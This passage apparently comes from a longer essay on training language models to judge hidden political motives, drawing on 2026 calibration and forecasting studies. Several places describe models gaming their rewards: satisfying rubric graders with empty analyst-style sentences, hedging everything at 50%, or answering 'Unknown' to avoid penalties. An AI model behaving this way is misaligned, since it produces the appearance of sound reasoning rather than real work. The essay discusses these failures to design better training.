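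The closest evidence comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain cancer cell, then showed them related experimental results one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could often tell true hypotheses from false ones, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time. Models also tended to change their estimates more than the evidence justified. Training with proper scoring rules reduced these problems.

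The researchers then trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. By analogy, a model trained on forecasts might learn to avoid giving 90% estimates about the president's motives without getting any better at recognising a pretext. The calibration result may also be too optimistic. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every field, so a model could look well calibrated in the third field by learning to keep its estimates near 50%. That strategy could fail on official explanations, because the share that are pretexts is not fixed at half.

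Calibration learned on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another, and whether it does depends partly on the training method. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), Brier-based training reduced a model's calibration error on trivia from 42 points to 16, but left its error on an unfamiliar set of maths problems at 33 points, about the same as before training. Another method in the paper, based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, reduced the maths error to 3 points.

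Transfer from forecasting to motives is especially doubtful for two reasons. First, forecasting datasets leave out questions like those about motives. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 dataset excludes any question that can't be resolved unambiguously, and Chandak and colleagues discarded 60% of their draft questions, most often because the source article didn't clearly settle the answer. Second, training on forecasts rewards a model for predicting what someone will do, whatever their reason. If a president who wants votes and one who fears smugglers would both keep the crossing closed until the election, a model can predict the closure perfectly without learning to tell the two motives apart.

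This second objection is weaker when different motives lead to different actions. Training a model to predict whether borders will reopen after elections, over many cases, may also teach it to recognize when closures are meant to win votes. Transfer is therefore most plausible for motives that affect what happens next, which are also the ones that matter most to a haulage company choosing a route.

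An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take three copies of one model, leave one alone, train another on forecasts about sport, weather and prices, and train the third on forecasts about political decisions. They would then pay several hundred people to play officials. Each player would draw a secret aim by lot, make a decision and write a public justification, with a bonus for convincing readers that it was sincere. All three models would read each decision and its justification, then give a probability for each possible aim.

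People would write the justifications, so the test would include human evasions instead of a program's imitations, and the researchers would still know every aim. They should report calibration separately from the ability to distinguish aims. If the copy trained on sport and weather became better calibrated, general caution would have carried over. If only the copy trained on politics got better at distinguishing aims, the benefit would have come from learning how politicians behave. If neither improved, developers would need to train on motives directly.

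If the difference between two models' penalties varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 440 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02. A small set of real cases from newly opened archives would also be a useful check, because players have much less to lose than a president.

### Artificial cases

A developer could train a model directly on questions about motives, using invented cases like those proposed for testing calibration. Because the developer knows the correct probabilities, it can reward the model for answering 50% when 50% is right, instead of relying on luck to average out over thousands of guesses. It can also invent as many cases as it needs without accusing a real person.

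The main danger is that the model learns the habits of whoever wrote the cases. Chandak and colleagues told a model to write questions that didn't contain the answer, but over 40% of the questions they selected did. Training on the uncorrected questions made their forecaster worse. Similarly, if a model is told that a president closed a border to win votes, it may make the president sound shifty when it writes up the case. A model trained on such cases would learn to detect shifty prose, which wouldn't help it judge a statement written by a skilled press office.

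To keep giveaways out of artificial cases, one model could write each piece of evidence without knowing the motive, and another could search the finished case for clues that reveal it. Artificial cases would not teach a model about real governments, so they are better for teaching it how far to shift its judgment on given evidence than for teaching it how strongly a real audit or postponement indicates a motive.

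### Written rules and consistent answers

For real events with no known motive, a developer can write rules and have a second model grade answers against them. The rules might follow ODNI's standards, for example by requiring the chatbot to name a finding that would lower its estimate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) applies this kind of grading to forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) objects that such rules put a step between the training signal and the real goal, since they reward whatever the grader considers good reasoning, while a forecast can be scored against the event itself.

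Rules therefore encourage a model to copy the form of an analyst's report, for example by listing the adviser's memo as an assumption even when the memo didn't affect its estimate. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that the form alone does little to improve calibration. When they told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without this analysis.

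A developer can change the case to make it harder for the chatbot to satisfy the rules with empty sentences. If the chatbot says that its estimate depends on the memo, the developer removes the memo and asks again. The answer earns the reward only if the estimate falls by a reasonable amount.

Paired questions can also train a model to treat users alike. The two questions should present the same evidence and differ only in the user's politics or tone. If the model gives an electoral motive a probability of 80% when the user opposes the president and 30% when the user supports the president, the developer could subtract the square of the difference, 0.25, from the reward. This penalty must be combined with a reward for accuracy, since a model could avoid it completely by always answering 50%.

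### Hedging and the raters' politics

A developer who trains a model mainly to avoid overconfidence may end up with one that hedges everything, and telling everyone 50% is an extreme case of this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the base rate can have a calibration error of zero. With a base rate of 40%, that forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.24. A model that correctly gives half the cases 70% and the other half 10% is just as well calibrated, but its penalty is 0.15. Developers should therefore base the reward on the Brier score, or another proper score, and use calibration error only as a diagnostic.

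Even a sound reward can produce hedging in practice. Chandak and colleagues first used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, and their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Under that formula, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, scores an average of only 0.0025 points, so the model had little incentive to guess. Adding another point for a correct answer raised the average to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Under the original reward, a model would have the same weak incentive to guess on hard questions about motives.

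Human raters create a different problem, because their labels depend on their politics. Suppose 70% of the president's opponents and 20% of his supporters would call the smuggling story a pretext. If four-fifths of the raters are opponents and the rest are supporters, 60% of the labels will be "pretext", but an evenly split panel would produce 45%. A model trained to match the labels would learn the panel's political slant. Penalising inconsistent answers wouldn't correct this, because the model could give the same slanted estimate to everyone.

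Balancing the panel removes that dependence, but 45% could still be wrong. Asking raters narrower questions with the names and parties removed is safer, such as whether a dated document supports the order of events in an answer. Grading models need the same precautions because they may have learned political biases from people's judgements. Forecasts avoid much of this problem because they are scored against what happens, although someone still chooses the questions. Chandak and colleagues drew their training articles from five English-language outlets, and warn that relying on news skews the questions.

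### What training cannot supply

Training can improve how a model uses evidence, but it can't supply evidence about a breaking event. Chandak and colleagues found that supplying relevant news articles raised forecasting accuracy by 9 to 18%. But as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that earns points only for right answers will still guess whenever its search finds nothing useful.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to run its own searches before forecasting. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 per question to 2.25, and its calibration error fell from 18.5 points to 12.8. It also narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier penalty of 0.254 against 0.256. But the questions were hard, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250.

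Access to Polymarket's prices, which combine what many traders know, made a much larger difference. When models could see the prices, their penalties fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, and the researchers found that removing the prices raised penalties by several times as much as any training had lowered them. No such market could exist for most hidden motives, because nobody could settle the bets.

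On the evening of the border closure, even the best-trained model could do little more than recognise how little evidence the reports contain and keep its estimates close to the base rates. To do better, it would need someone to obtain the order, establish when the police report was written or find out who had read the adviser's memo.
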